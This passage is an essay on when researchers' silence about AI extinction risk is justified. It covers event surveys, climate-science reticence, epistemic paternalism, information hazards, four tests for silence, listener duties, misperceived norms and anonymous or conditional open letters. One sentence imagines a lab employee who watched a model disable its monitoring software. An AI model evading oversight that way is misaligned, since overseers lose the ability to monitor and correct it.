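On 11 March 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on his book. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then spent about 35 minutes questioning him and raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results of anonymous surveys that attendees took before and after the event. About 180 people came, and the researchers could match the two surveys for 89 of them. The main question asked for the probability that AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies proceed largely unimpeded.

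| How much they already knew | People | Raised their estimate | Kept it | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% |
| Everyone matched | 89 | 33% | 61% | 7% |

The median answer rose from the 40–60 per cent band to the 60–80 per cent band. None of these 15 lowered their estimates, as some should have if blunt talk generally made newcomers dismiss the subject. The experts may have kept their estimates because they had heard the arguments before or found Kestin's counterarguments stronger than other people did. Only two of the ten changed their estimates, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

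People who come to an evening event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are unusually willing to hear its message. Before the talk, 93 per cent of the matched attendees already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Another 40 attendees answered only the first survey, and they could include people the talk had put off. The study also had no second audience that heard a milder talk, and one of its two authors was the speaker. Most importantly, the survey measured attendees' views about AI but not their opinion of Soares, so a listener could raise her estimate of the risk and still decide that he exaggerates.

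A larger study tested a different fear about candour, that talk of extinction makes people care less about present harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) showed news headlines about AI to 10,800 participants across three online experiments. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. The participants did not choose which headlines they saw, so this result avoids the Harvard study's problem with volunteers. The experiments did not test whether people would trust a scientist who said the same thing to them in person.

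### What happened to cautious climate scientists

Climate scientists have argued about the same choice for much longer. In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (2007), the NASA climatologist James Hansen describes giving evidence in a case that car manufacturers brought against California. He had said the sea would probably rise by more than a metre this century if emissions continued as usual. When the manufacturers' lawyer asked him to name a glaciologist who publicly agreed, he could not immediately do so. Yet experts on ice sheets had seemed deeply concerned to him in conversations and emails. He thought scientists felt pressure to be conservative, and that their reticence could delay action until it was too late.

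Hansen was describing his own impressions. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?*, compared published predictions with later observations. They found that the assessments of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had underestimated several important effects of warming and overestimated less often. They suggested that scientific norms such as restraint and dispassion push researchers towards less alarming estimates. They reviewed selected cases, so their evidence could not show how strong this tendency is across climate science as a whole.

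Later comparisons give a more mixed picture. Hausfather and colleagues (2020) examined 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007. They found that 14 were consistent with observed temperatures after adjusting for differences between the assumed and actual levels of greenhouse gases and other influences. Törnqvist and colleagues (2025) checked the IPCC's sea-level projection from the mid-1990s. It implied a rise of about 8 centimetres over the next 30 years, and the sea rose by about 9. But the projected contribution of melting ice sheets was more than 2 centimetres too low. Caution therefore doesn't seem to have distorted climate science in general, though it may have affected projections of ice-sheet loss, the poorly understood area that worried Hansen.

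AI researchers cannot check their estimates of extinction risk this way. The climate record shows that researchers in a respectable field can lean towards reassurance without lying, but it is no reason to assume that AI researchers do the same.

Climate researchers have also tested whether speaking out damages a scientist's credibility. Kotcher, Myers and colleagues (2017) showed 1,235 Americans one of six statements by an invented climate scientist, ranging from plain information to support for a particular policy. People found him about equally credible in every version except the one in which he called for more nuclear power stations, which lowered his credibility. This suggests that scientists can say more without losing credibility than many of them fear, but can lose trust by making a specific demand that their audience dislikes. For a worried AI researcher, stating a probability might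 be safer than calling for a halt.

Dire messages can still backfire. In a small experiment with 97 students, Feinberg and Willer (2011) varied the ending of an article about global warming. Among students who strongly believed that the world is fair, those who read a bleak ending became more sceptical about warming than those who read one about possible solutions. García Martínez learned something similar when a parliamentarian interrupted her to ask what he could do. She now mentions practical steps earlier in the conversation, without understating the danger.

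A group like ControlAI could test its own wording in the same way. It could randomly divide the legislators it has not yet approached into two halves, and offer one half a briefing on extinction and the other a briefing that starts with fraud and deepfakes. For everyone it invited, it would record whether they accepted, whether they later supported binding regulation, and whether they agreed to meet again a year afterwards. This would remove the main weakness of the present evidence, which is that blunt speakers have mostly addressed people who agreed to listen. The test would work for backbenchers, because there are hundreds of them, but there are too few ministers to divide into groups.

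## How can justified reticence be told from unjust silencing?

Management researchers often classify silence at work by its motive. Van Dyne, Ang and Botero (2003), in *Conceptualizing Employee Silence and Employee Voice as Multidimensional Constructs*, distinguish three kinds. Silence is acquiescent if an employee has given up and expects speaking to change nothing, defensive if she is afraid for herself, and prosocial if she wants to help colleagues or the organisation, for instance by keeping a confidence. Knoll and van Dick's *Do I Hear the Whistle…?* (2013) adds opportunistic silence, which means hiding what one knows to keep an advantage over others or avoid extra work. Employees seem able to tell these motives apart, since the answers of 8,222 people in 33 countries, surveyed in *International Differences in Employee Silence Motives* (Knoll, Götz and colleagues, 2021), separated into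 the four kinds fairly consistently.

A person's motive for staying silent doesn't show whether her hearers are fair, so we can't separate justified reticence from unjust silencing by approving of prosocial silence and condemning the opportunistic kind. Suppose two engineers at a frontier lab each keep quiet to protect their colleagues. One wants to correct a junior colleague's small mistake in private. The other thinks the next model could be catastrophically dangerous, but her manager punishes the whole team when anyone says so. Both silences are prosocial, but only the second engineer is responding to an unfair hearer. Defensive silence varies in the same way, since an engineer may be hiding a worry from a vindictive manager or hiding her own carelessness from a reasonable one.

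The motives for silence are also hard to judge from outside. Van Dyne and her co-authors predict that observers will misjudge the reasons for silence more often than the reasons for speech, because silence gives them little evidence. A manager could mistake an employee's loyal silence for laziness, or admire the restraint of someone who has given up. Silent people may also misjudge their own motives. According to a summary of Kish-Gephart, Detert and colleagues' *Silenced by Fear* (2009), repeated fear can become a habit of avoidance that continues without a new threat and looks like resignation. A researcher whose colleagues mocked her for mentioning extinction in 2014 might sincerely say in 2026 that the subject doesn't interest her.

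### Withholding testimony for the hearer's sake

Joly Chock and Matheson focus instead on the hearer, arguing that testimonial smothering is a permissible form of epistemic paternalism, which means interfering with what people learn, without asking them, to improve their beliefs. The philosopher Alvin Goldman introduced the term in 1991, using American rules of evidence as his main example. A court may keep true information about a defendant's past convictions from the jury because jurors are likely to read too much into it.

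Joly Chock and Matheson take three conditions for epistemic paternalism from the philosopher Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij, and argue that smothering meets all of them:

1. Interference: the speaker affects the hearer's inquiry. Withholding testimony does this, because the hearer would otherwise have had different beliefs.
2. Non-consultation: the speaker doesn't get the hearer's consent. Someone who smothers her testimony decides for herself that her hearer can't handle it.
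3. Improvement: the speaker acts at least partly to make the hearer better off epistemically, which usually means giving him more true beliefs or fewer false ones.

The improvement condition is the hardest to meet. In Crenshaw's example, a woman keeps quiet about violence at home mainly to protect Black men from a stereotype. Joly Chock and Matheson accept this, but point out that she protects them by keeping her hearers from acquiring or strengthening a false belief. They think this meets the condition, even though improving her hearers' beliefs is her means rather than her goal.

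They then use two further conditions from Ahlstrom-Vij, which together suffice to justify epistemic paternalism. The speaker's epistemic reasons must not conflict with her other reasons, and her evidence must make it highly likely that everyone affected will benefit epistemically. They argue that in smothering, speaking would spread a false belief and cause social or material harm, so both kinds of reason favour silence. The hearers have already shown their incompetence, so the speaker can reasonably expect silence to turn out better. They add that a duty to speak would force victims of epistemic injustice to contribute to more of it.

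Joly Chock and Matheson's claim that the reasons don't conflict is doubtful even in their main example. The woman also has a strong moral reason to speak, since silence may leave her in danger. At one point they say only that the reasons agree "in many cases". A worried AI researcher faces a similar conflict if she is right about the danger, because her silence could deprive people of a warning. The two conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so when they aren't both met, the argument leaves open whether she should speak.

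The argument also has trouble with people who hold back to protect themselves. One job applicant in 2014 hid her fear of AI from a hiring committee after a member joked about murderous programs. If she expected the committee to think she was afraid of robots waking up, she prevented that false belief in order to get the job, but left the committee with another, that she cared only about making systems reliable. If she expected the committee to understand her and hire someone else, she kept a true belief from it. In that case her silence improved nobody's beliefs, so it wasn't paternalism.

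She needs a different defence, and there are at least two. Nobody owes a hiring committee a full account of their fears. And if the committee was unfair, it would be harsh to demand that she give up a career to tell the truth to people who wouldn't listen properly. Both defences rest on what we can reasonably ask of her, not on any benefit to the committee.

### Good reasons that do not depend on the hearers' faults

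*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone to cause it. The information can be specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, or a general idea, such as growing bacteria in rising levels of an antibiotic to breed resistance. Drawing attention to published facts can also help an enemy who doesn't know where to look. A researcher who finds a reliable way to make a model help with a biological weapon therefore has good reason to tell only the people who can fix it. This differs from smothering, in which a speaker holds back because hearers can't understand, since the hearers who best understand the researcher's finding may be the most dangerous.

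An information hazard justifies hiding only the dangerous part. The researcher could still say publicly that the model's safeguards had failed, if this didn't help anyone exploit the failure. The statement that AI could cause human extinction doesn't explain how to cause it, so it is rarely hazardous in the way a pathogen's sequence is. Bostrom also warns that clumsy secrecy can backfire, citing Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, a dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

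Bostrom's list also includes a hazard that does depend on a fault in the hearers. A signaling hazard arises when serious academics avoid a topic that attracts crackpots because they fear looking like crackpots too. This hazard can unfairly damage researchers' reputations, and society loses if the ablest researchers avoid an important subject or study it less effectively, for example by using excessive formalism that crackpots would find hard to imitate. AI researchers before 2023 could have had this fear about discussing human extinction. Their silence would have been prudent, but colleagues who judged the worry by who else held it would have been treating them unfairly. Calling something an information hazard therefore doesn't settle whether anyone has wronged the speaker.

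Confidentiality can justify silence before any audience, including one that would understand. A lab employee may think the public would understand an unreleased model's weaknesses perfectly well, and still keep them secret because she promised to. Her promise is a good reason for silence if it protects a real secret and still lets her report a danger to officials.

Uncertainty is a weaker reason for silence than it seems. *Employee silence motives* (Brinsfield, 2013) identifies six motives for silence, including diffidence. But a diffident researcher can still qualify her claim, so her uncertainty is a reason to drop it only if her listeners are likely to ignore the qualification.

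### When dissent harms the public

A speaker may also hold back because her claim could mislead people. Nash (2019) argues in *On the Political Costs of Scientific Dissent* that some dissent about science does serious public harm. Nash calls dissent problematic if it puts something of value at significant risk and there is good reason to think that it is unsubstantiated or misrepresents the evidence or somebody's position. The tobacco industry's public denials that smoking caused disease are a leading example.

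According to the argument, people deciding whether to support a policy care how likely the relevant factual claims are, but they usually can't test those claims themselves. They rely on what experts say and on signs of how far to trust them, such as how much the experts agree. Misleading dissent can distort both. Nash imagines León, who dislikes government interference and thinks it unlikely that second-hand smoke raises non-smokers' risk of lung cancer by 15 to 20 per cent, so he strongly opposes a ban on smoking at work. Once he accepts that the claim is at least 95 per cent likely to be true, he weakly supports the ban, although his values haven't changed. If misleading dissent had kept him from learning how far experts agreed, he would have continued to oppose a policy that his own values favoured.

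The philosophers Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann think that trying to discourage such dissent is misguided and dangerous, partly because they fear it will frighten off critics whom scientists ought to hear. Nash replies that leaving dissent unchecked can silence people too. For example, the South African president Thabo Mbeki's public denial that HIV causes AIDS suppressed disagreement about policy within his own party. Nash recommends judging each case separately, which seems right, since either approach can silence someone who deserves a hearing.

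There is no consensus about extinction from AI comparable to the one about smoking, so an opinion on it is seldom dissent in Nash's sense. But the worry about misleading people still applies. Someone who says that most AI researchers expect extinction misrepresents expert opinion, and so does someone who says no serious researcher is worried. The conference speaker misrepresents nobody if she calls one in ten her own estimate and admits that no tested method produced it. León's case also counts against too much silence, because experts who hide their worries can distort the public's view of expert opinion just as misleading dissent does.

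### Four tests

Four questions help in judging a particular silence:

1. The fair-audience test: would the speaker still hold back before a fair and competent audience?
2. The quality test: does the cost of speaking depend on how good the claim is?
3. The openness test: could the speaker defend her silence openly?
4. The reliance test: does her silence mislead people who rely on her?

The fair-audience test shows whether the hearers are part of the reason for a speaker's silence, which her motive alone can't show. We imagine replacing the actual hearers with people who would understand the claim and judge it on its merits, while everything else stays the same. If a researcher would still hide a dangerous method from these people, she isn't hiding it because her actual hearers are unfair. A fair audience may still disagree with her, so if she would speak only to people who agreed with her,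 her silence doesn't show that her hearers are at fault. Because the test relies on the speaker's beliefs about her hearers, which could be wrong, it gives a reason to suspect unfairness but doesn't prove it.

The quality test helps separate criticism from punishment. A journal that rejects badly argued papers gives authors a reason to argue better or keep quiet, which is useful pressure. If a careful argument for taking extinction seriously draws the same penalty as a careless one, the pressure can't improve anybody's arguments. People who disagree about AI will also disagree about which arguments are good, but they can still check, for example, whether referees demand as much evidence from papers that dismiss the risk as from papers that warn of it, or whether a critic can state the argument accurately. The test doesn't suit confidential facts, since a company may fairly punish someone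 for leaking a trade secret even if the leak is accurate.

The openness test is useful because people can't object to a practice they don't know about. Nash asks those who decide how to treat dissent to explain their evidence, their values and the trade-offs they accept. We can ask something similar of a speaker who withholds her views, without requiring her to reveal them. An employee can say, "I don't discuss unreleased models", and her listeners then know not to infer anything from her silence. But it would be absurd to require an abused woman to explain her silence to her abuser. Someone in a weak position should only have to be able to defend her silence to a fair outsider. We can ask more of a powerful person, who should be able to defend his silence to the people he leaves uninformed.

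Finally, the reliance test matters because silence does most harm to people who reasonably expect to hear about a danger. In one of Nash's examples, a smoker asks her doctor for help with quitting. The doctor recommends a drug but mentions that two recent studies have linked it to a slightly higher risk of psychosis in people with psychiatric disorders, though the evidence is very limited. The patient has had a psychiatric illness and cares about her mental health above all, so she chooses another drug. If the doctor had left out the risk because it was uncertain, she might have asked for a drug she didn't want. Nash describes a patient misled in this way as "pre-emptively silenced", because she can't say what she would have said if she had known the facts. (Fricker uses the same phrase for people whom nobody asks.)

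The fair-audience and quality tests mainly concern whether someone is wronging the speaker, while the openness and reliance tests mainly concern whether she is failing other people. These are separate questions. If OpenAI's exit agreement kept a former employee from warning regulators, the company wronged her and the public lost a warning. We might excuse her because she had so much to lose by speaking, but the regulators would know no more than if she had hidden the danger for selfish reasons.

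### An adviser, an executive and a sceptic

The tests give different results in three cases. An adviser leaves extinction out of her briefings because she wants the minister to keep meeting with her. An executive tells friends that his company's work could kill everyone but uses much milder language in the press, as Coxon accused many lab executives of doing. A sceptic asks an AI safety foundation for a grant without mentioning that she thinks its main fear is unfounded.

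| Test | Adviser | Executive | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair audience: would they still hold back? | Probably not | Probably, if the motive is commercial | Probably not |
| Quality: does the cost depend on how good the claim is? | Not if the minister rejects the subject outright | Partly, but a convincing warning may cost more | It should, but applicants can rarely tell |
| Openness: could they defend the silence? | To an outsider, but hardly to the minister | Hardly | To an outsider |
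| Reliance: does the silence mislead anyone? | Yes, if the minister expects a full account | Yes | Yes, if the foundation asks for her view or takes it for granted |

The minister wrongs the adviser if he would stop seeing anyone who mentioned extinction, however good their reasons. But she may never have found out whether he would. If he is worried himself, like the official at Soares's dinner, then nobody has wronged her, and she has withheld something he wanted to know.

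Whether she fails him also depends on what he asked her to do. If he hired her to explain fraud, he has no reason to think she has covered everything. But if he asks for the gravest dangers from AI and she stops at deepfakes, he may plan for the wrong dangers. She could avoid misleading him by saying she would like to discuss more serious risks at another meeting. That might make the second meeting harder to get, but he would know her list was incomplete.

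The executive has much less claim to sympathy. He might fairly complain that newspapers garble estimates of risk, as some did with Hubinger's, and a fair press would remove that reason for mild wording. But he can publish a long essay under his own name, so he doesn't depend on a reporter's summary. If he softens his words because investors would understand them and sell their shares, his reason isn't that the audience is incompetent. The most convincing warnings might frighten investors most, which gives him a reason to hide the warnings people most need, but the investors don't wrong him by responding to what he says.

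An executive who sounds more worried about AI in private than in public fails the public if regulators and voters rely on the milder version. A difference in tone isn't enough to show that he has failed them, because people exaggerate among friends. If he says "we're all going to die" at dinner and "this is a serious risk" on television, he may have the same probability in mind both times. It would matter more if he told colleagues the chance was 30 per cent and let a parliamentary committee believe he thought it negligible. He would struggle to explain that to the committee. His employees may also copy his public caution, and they have fewer ways to make themselves heard.

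The sceptic needs the money, so a fair outsider could understand why she keeps quiet. The foundation wrongs her if it would reject her promising method only because she doubts anyone will need it. But she might be mistaken about the foundation, as the scholars who warned Cremer about angry funders may have been.

How much her silence matters depends on what the foundation does with her application. If it only wants to know whether her method works, her general opinion of the risk may be irrelevant. If the form asks how likely she thinks deceptive alignment is, an evasive answer misleads the people who pay her. The foundation could also wrongly treat many apparently worried applications as evidence that the danger is serious. She would then have contributed to that mistake, even if the foundation's unfairness had made her afraid to correct it.

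## What can listeners do so that people speak?

A speaker who smothers her testimony is responding to something her listeners have shown her, so they can change what she does before she speaks. Sometimes a small change is enough, as with the clinic posters that reassured some abused women.

Listeners can also discourage people from speaking by not asking. Warman cites studies in which many abused women would have preferred their doctors to raise the subject, while some doctors avoided it for fear of "opening Pandora's box". A patient may take this reluctance as a sign that she shouldn't mention the abuse. A minister who never asks about the worst outcomes of AI may give his adviser the same impression, even if he avoids the question only because he wouldn't know what to do about the answer.

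### How a hearer can show competence

Suppose the minister does ask his adviser what she most fears from AI, and she answers that there is a one in ten chance it will kill everyone. He can say back in his own words that she expects humanity to survive but thinks the danger is far too great to ignore. He can ask what period her number covers and how much of it rests on test results. If he doesn't see why engineers couldn't switch off a dangerous system, he can admit that. She then knows that he hasn't mistaken her estimate for a prediction that everyone will die, and that he notices when he doesn't understand something.

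Listeners can show that they have understood a speaker's claim by restating it accurately, which someone who has misunderstood it usually can't do. This is better evidence of understanding than an announcement that all views are welcome. Restating also works for doubts about AI risk. An AI safety foundation could ask applicants for their best argument against its main fear, then summarise that argument fairly in its reply.

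Dormandy (2020), in *Exploitative Epistemic Trust*, adds that a competent hearer tries to grasp the speaker's concepts instead of making her use his, and considers that a misunderstanding may be his own fault. Afterwards, he owes it to her not to "touch up" her story for other people, quote her out of context, or ignore the risks she took in telling him. A journalist could meet much of this duty by reading a lab employee's estimate back to them before publishing it, including the date and any conditions attached to it.

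Besides understanding what people say, listeners need to avoid punishing them for saying it. McWilliams (2024), in *Testimonial Withdrawal and The Ontology of Testimonial Injustice*, argues that an audience's reaction to testimony can be a source of injustice too. If a manager restates an engineer's worry perfectly but then leaves her out of the next project, her colleagues will learn more from her exclusion than from how well he listened. Whistleblower law covers only some reports, so managers have to provide much of the protection from retaliation themselves.

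### Hearing someone out without believing her

Dormandy discusses Sanford Goldberg's claim that anyone who testifies can expect her hearer to seriously consider believing what she says and to judge her credentials fairly. A minister can do both and still reject his adviser's estimate.

Dormandy makes two exceptions to this duty. One is for speakers who already take up too much of the conversation, such as a knowledgeable creative director who talks so much at board meetings that equally qualified colleagues can't share what they know. The other is for hearers who have a right not to know something, such as a man whose friend keeps telling him other people's sexual secrets. This right has limits, since a criminal may have no right to remain ignorant of the harm he did. By the same reasoning, a minister responsible for AI safety can't decline to discuss human extinction, though a dinner guest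 can.

If hearers also had a duty to *invite* testimony, it could reasonably grow with the stakes and with the speaker's access to evidence. If it depended on the stakes alone, hearers would owe a hearing to anyone who claimed that the world was about to end, and a minister's office could spend all its time on asteroids, phone masts and secret weapons. Suppose the minister has one free hour and can meet either a stranger who has read about superintelligence or a lab employee who has watched a model disable its monitoring software. Both fear extinction, but only the employee is likely to tell him something he couldn't read for himself.

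Sceptics with access to evidence also have a strong claim to a hearing. An engineer who knows that a faulty script produced a frightening test result should get that hour before a famous scientist who has only read about the test. The minister doesn't have to hear everybody personally. His staff can read letters, group similar warnings and pass on whatever is new.

### When speakers and hearers exploit each other

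Listeners have reason to be careful, because speakers can take advantage of their trust. Dormandy defines exploitation as using someone's vulnerability for one's own gain, and argues that it doesn't require a lie. She describes a contractor who sincerely means to paint a house safely but saves money by buying the cheapest paint without checking what is in it, so the occupants breathe toxins.

A campaigner who raises money by repeating a 50 per cent estimate of the chance of extinction, without finding out where it came from, is like the contractor. Donors may lose sleep or change careers over a number nobody checked. An executive who tells the public that his models are safe, without reading his own staff's test reports, does the same thing with a reassuring claim. Dormandy's main examples of careless speakers are people with more social power than their hearers, so her account fits the executive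 better than a junior employee.

Hearers can exploit speakers too, even by trusting them. Dormandy gives the example of a member of a disadvantaged group whom well-meaning people keep asking to educate them, which takes up her time and gets in the way of her other goals. The only sceptic in an AI safety organisation could be exploited in a milder way if colleagues ask her to argue the other side in every meeting. Dormandy recommends that hearers do some reading first and offer something in return. The colleagues could study published criticisms themselves and pay the sceptic for the hours she spends helping them. A journalist who wants a lab employee's story should find out what the employee could lose by telling it.

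### What Saudi husbands learned about their neighbours

People may stay silent even around good listeners if they wrongly assume that few others share their view. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, tested whether correcting this mistake changes behaviour. In October 2017 they brought 500 married men aged 18 to 35 to a hotel in Riyadh, in groups of about 30 from the same area. The men answered questions anonymously on their phones, and 87 per cent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. Each man also guessed how many others in his group would agree, with a $20 gift card for the closest guess, and about three-quarters guessed too low.

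They then showed a random half of the men how their group had really answered. Every man could choose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matched women with jobs. Three to five months later, the researchers phoned the men to ask what had happened since. In a separate experiment, a survey company offered about 300 women a day's work, either from home by phone or outside the home for higher pay. Before the women chose, the company told a random group of them that 82 per cent of young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home.

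| Outcome | Without the information | With the information |
|---|---|---|
| Husband signed his wife up for the job service | 23% | 32% |
| Wife had applied for a job outside the home, by his account | 6% | 16% |
| Wife had interviewed for one, by his account | 1% | 6% |
| Woman chose the day's work outside the home | 18% | 33% |
| Woman turned up to do it | 15% | 26% |

The increase in sign-ups came from men who had underestimated their neighbours' support. Among them, the share who signed up rose from 21 to about 33 per cent, while the other men's choices didn't change. This is strong evidence that the mistake had kept some of them from signing up. The later results are weaker, because they rely on husbands' reports and the researchers lost 24 per cent of the original sample. The study was also too small to show whether more wives had found jobs.

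A Saudi husband who learned that his neighbours agreed with him could act on it at once, but an AI lab employee who learns the same about her colleagues is still bound by her contract and could still lose her unvested shares. In a further survey, Bursztyn and colleagues found large misperceptions among men who rarely discussed the subject and very small ones among men who often did. Staff at the frontier labs were discussing extinction openly by September 2026, so they may already have a fair idea of one another's views, which would leave less misperception to correct.

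A colleague's estimate of risk is also evidence about the risk. An engineer who learns that half her team puts the chance of catastrophe above 10 per cent might speak up because she feels safer doing so or because she has become more worried. Bursztyn and colleagues could not fully separate these effects either, since they didn't ask the men for their own opinions again.

The wording of the question also matters. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* reports a later survey of students at King Saud University that largely reproduced the underestimates but found markedly different patterns in answers to questions about effects on the family. Lab employees could similarly estimate correctly how many colleagues fear extinction but misjudge how many would support a halt.

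### Surveys that protect the people who answer

A lab could try the Saudi method by surveying its staff anonymously and showing them the results. It should publish the whole range of answers, from no risk to near certainty, and not just the share who are worried, so that people who doubt the risk can see how many colleagues agree with them. The results could still discourage a doubter at an AI safety organisation if she learns that only 3 per cent of staff share her view. The Saudi experiment can't show how she would react, because it revealed a view that a large majority held.

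The bigger difficulty is keeping the answers anonymous. In Riyadh, the local surveyors had the men's names and phone numbers but never saw their answers. The researchers had the answers, but only the last three digits of each number, which they used to match the men's later replies. But anyone who combined the two sets of records could have identified about 95 per cent of the men, because few in the same group shared the same three digits. A lab survey would be safer if it collected no contact details and gave up following individuals over time. It should also avoid asking for both team and job title, which together may identify someone.

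The lab should also report how many people ignored the survey, since employees will get a false picture of one another if mostly the frightened ones reply.

### Signing without a name

An open letter can reassure readers that its signatories are real without naming them all. In February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI asked their companies to refuse the Pentagon's demands to use their models for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous killing. According to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), they wrote that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies, and "that strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand". Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reports more than 450 signatures, all from verified current employees. About half of the signatories withheld their names.

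*Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 statement that asked the US government to help develop ways to slow AI development, also allowed anonymous signatures. On 28 July, 267 of its 1,134 signatories were anonymous, or just under a quarter, according to a copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026). One would expect this lower share when companies support a letter instead of being its target, though the letters also differed in subject.

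Company support creates a different problem. The list of signatories began with chief scientists and other executives, and it included 533 people who worked at Anthropic, among them the chief executive. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, quotes a statement in which OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to the work the letter requested. No signatory seems to have complained of pressure, but an employee who disagreed might have worried that colleagues would notice her name was missing. Unnamed signatures give her some cover, since colleagues who can't find her name can't be sure that she didn't sign. Organisers could protect her better by also offering a statement of doubt, with the same checks and the same option to sign without being named.

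Readers also can't tell much from a signature about how strongly someone feels. Coxon signed under his own name six weeks before he resigned, and nothing on the list distinguished him from the other signatories. A long list doesn't end suspicion about motives either. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026), a Google engineer, explains why he signed and defends the signatories he knows as sincere. He suspects that people who accuse them of hype or regulatory capture are partly afraid that the warning is true. That may be true of some critics, but like them, he is guessing at other people's motives.

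Unnamed signatories can still be identified from the organisers' records. To confirm that someone works at OpenAI, an organiser usually has to learn who she is, and a hacker or a court could later obtain the list. The Ethereum Foundation's *Resilient civic participation* points out that the lists used as evidence against petitioners were static, so names stayed on them even after a change of regime. It describes a system in which the signer's device overwrites the secret material behind each signature once the period for disputing it has ended. Someone who seized the device after that couldn't reconstruct what she had signed.

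Other tools let people prove that they belong to an organisation without revealing who they are. *Today's ring signatures and related tools* mentions StealthNote, where employees with a company Google account can post as anonymous members of that company. Someone at a frontier lab who doubts AI risk could use it as easily as a colleague who worries about it. Either could still reveal who they are by describing a meeting that only four people attended. Readers would also know where the poster works but not whether they understand the subject.

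### Signing only if others do

A conditional letter would help people who are willing to be named but not to be among the first. An organiser collects signatures in secret and publishes them only if enough people sign.

An organiser who promises to publish a letter only after a set number of people sign has to choose that number well. Suppose 60 employees would sign a letter. Twenty of them want at least 10 names on it, 25 want at least 40, and 15 want at least 100. If the organiser promises to publish at 50 names, only the first two groups will sign, and the letter will stay unpublished with 45 names. If she instead lets each person state a minimum, she can publish those 45 names at once, because the list is long enough for everyone on it, and keep the names of the 15 most cautious people private.

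Evidence that conditional letters work in AI labs is hard to find, though the organisers of the 2023 statements similarly gathered names privately before publishing. A conditional letter could fail if someone leaked the names early, or if impostors pushed the count past the minimum. When the letter is a few names short, supporters may press reluctant colleagues to sign. The organiser can reduce that pressure by keeping the running total secret until the deadline.

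Sceptics in AI safety organisations might benefit most from a conditional letter, since there are few of them and they may depend on the same funders. Five researchers who each doubt that deceptive alignment is likely could agree to publish their reasons only if all five signed. If only four signed, the organiser would have to destroy the list and say nothing, because in such a small field news of a failed letter could start people guessing who was behind it.
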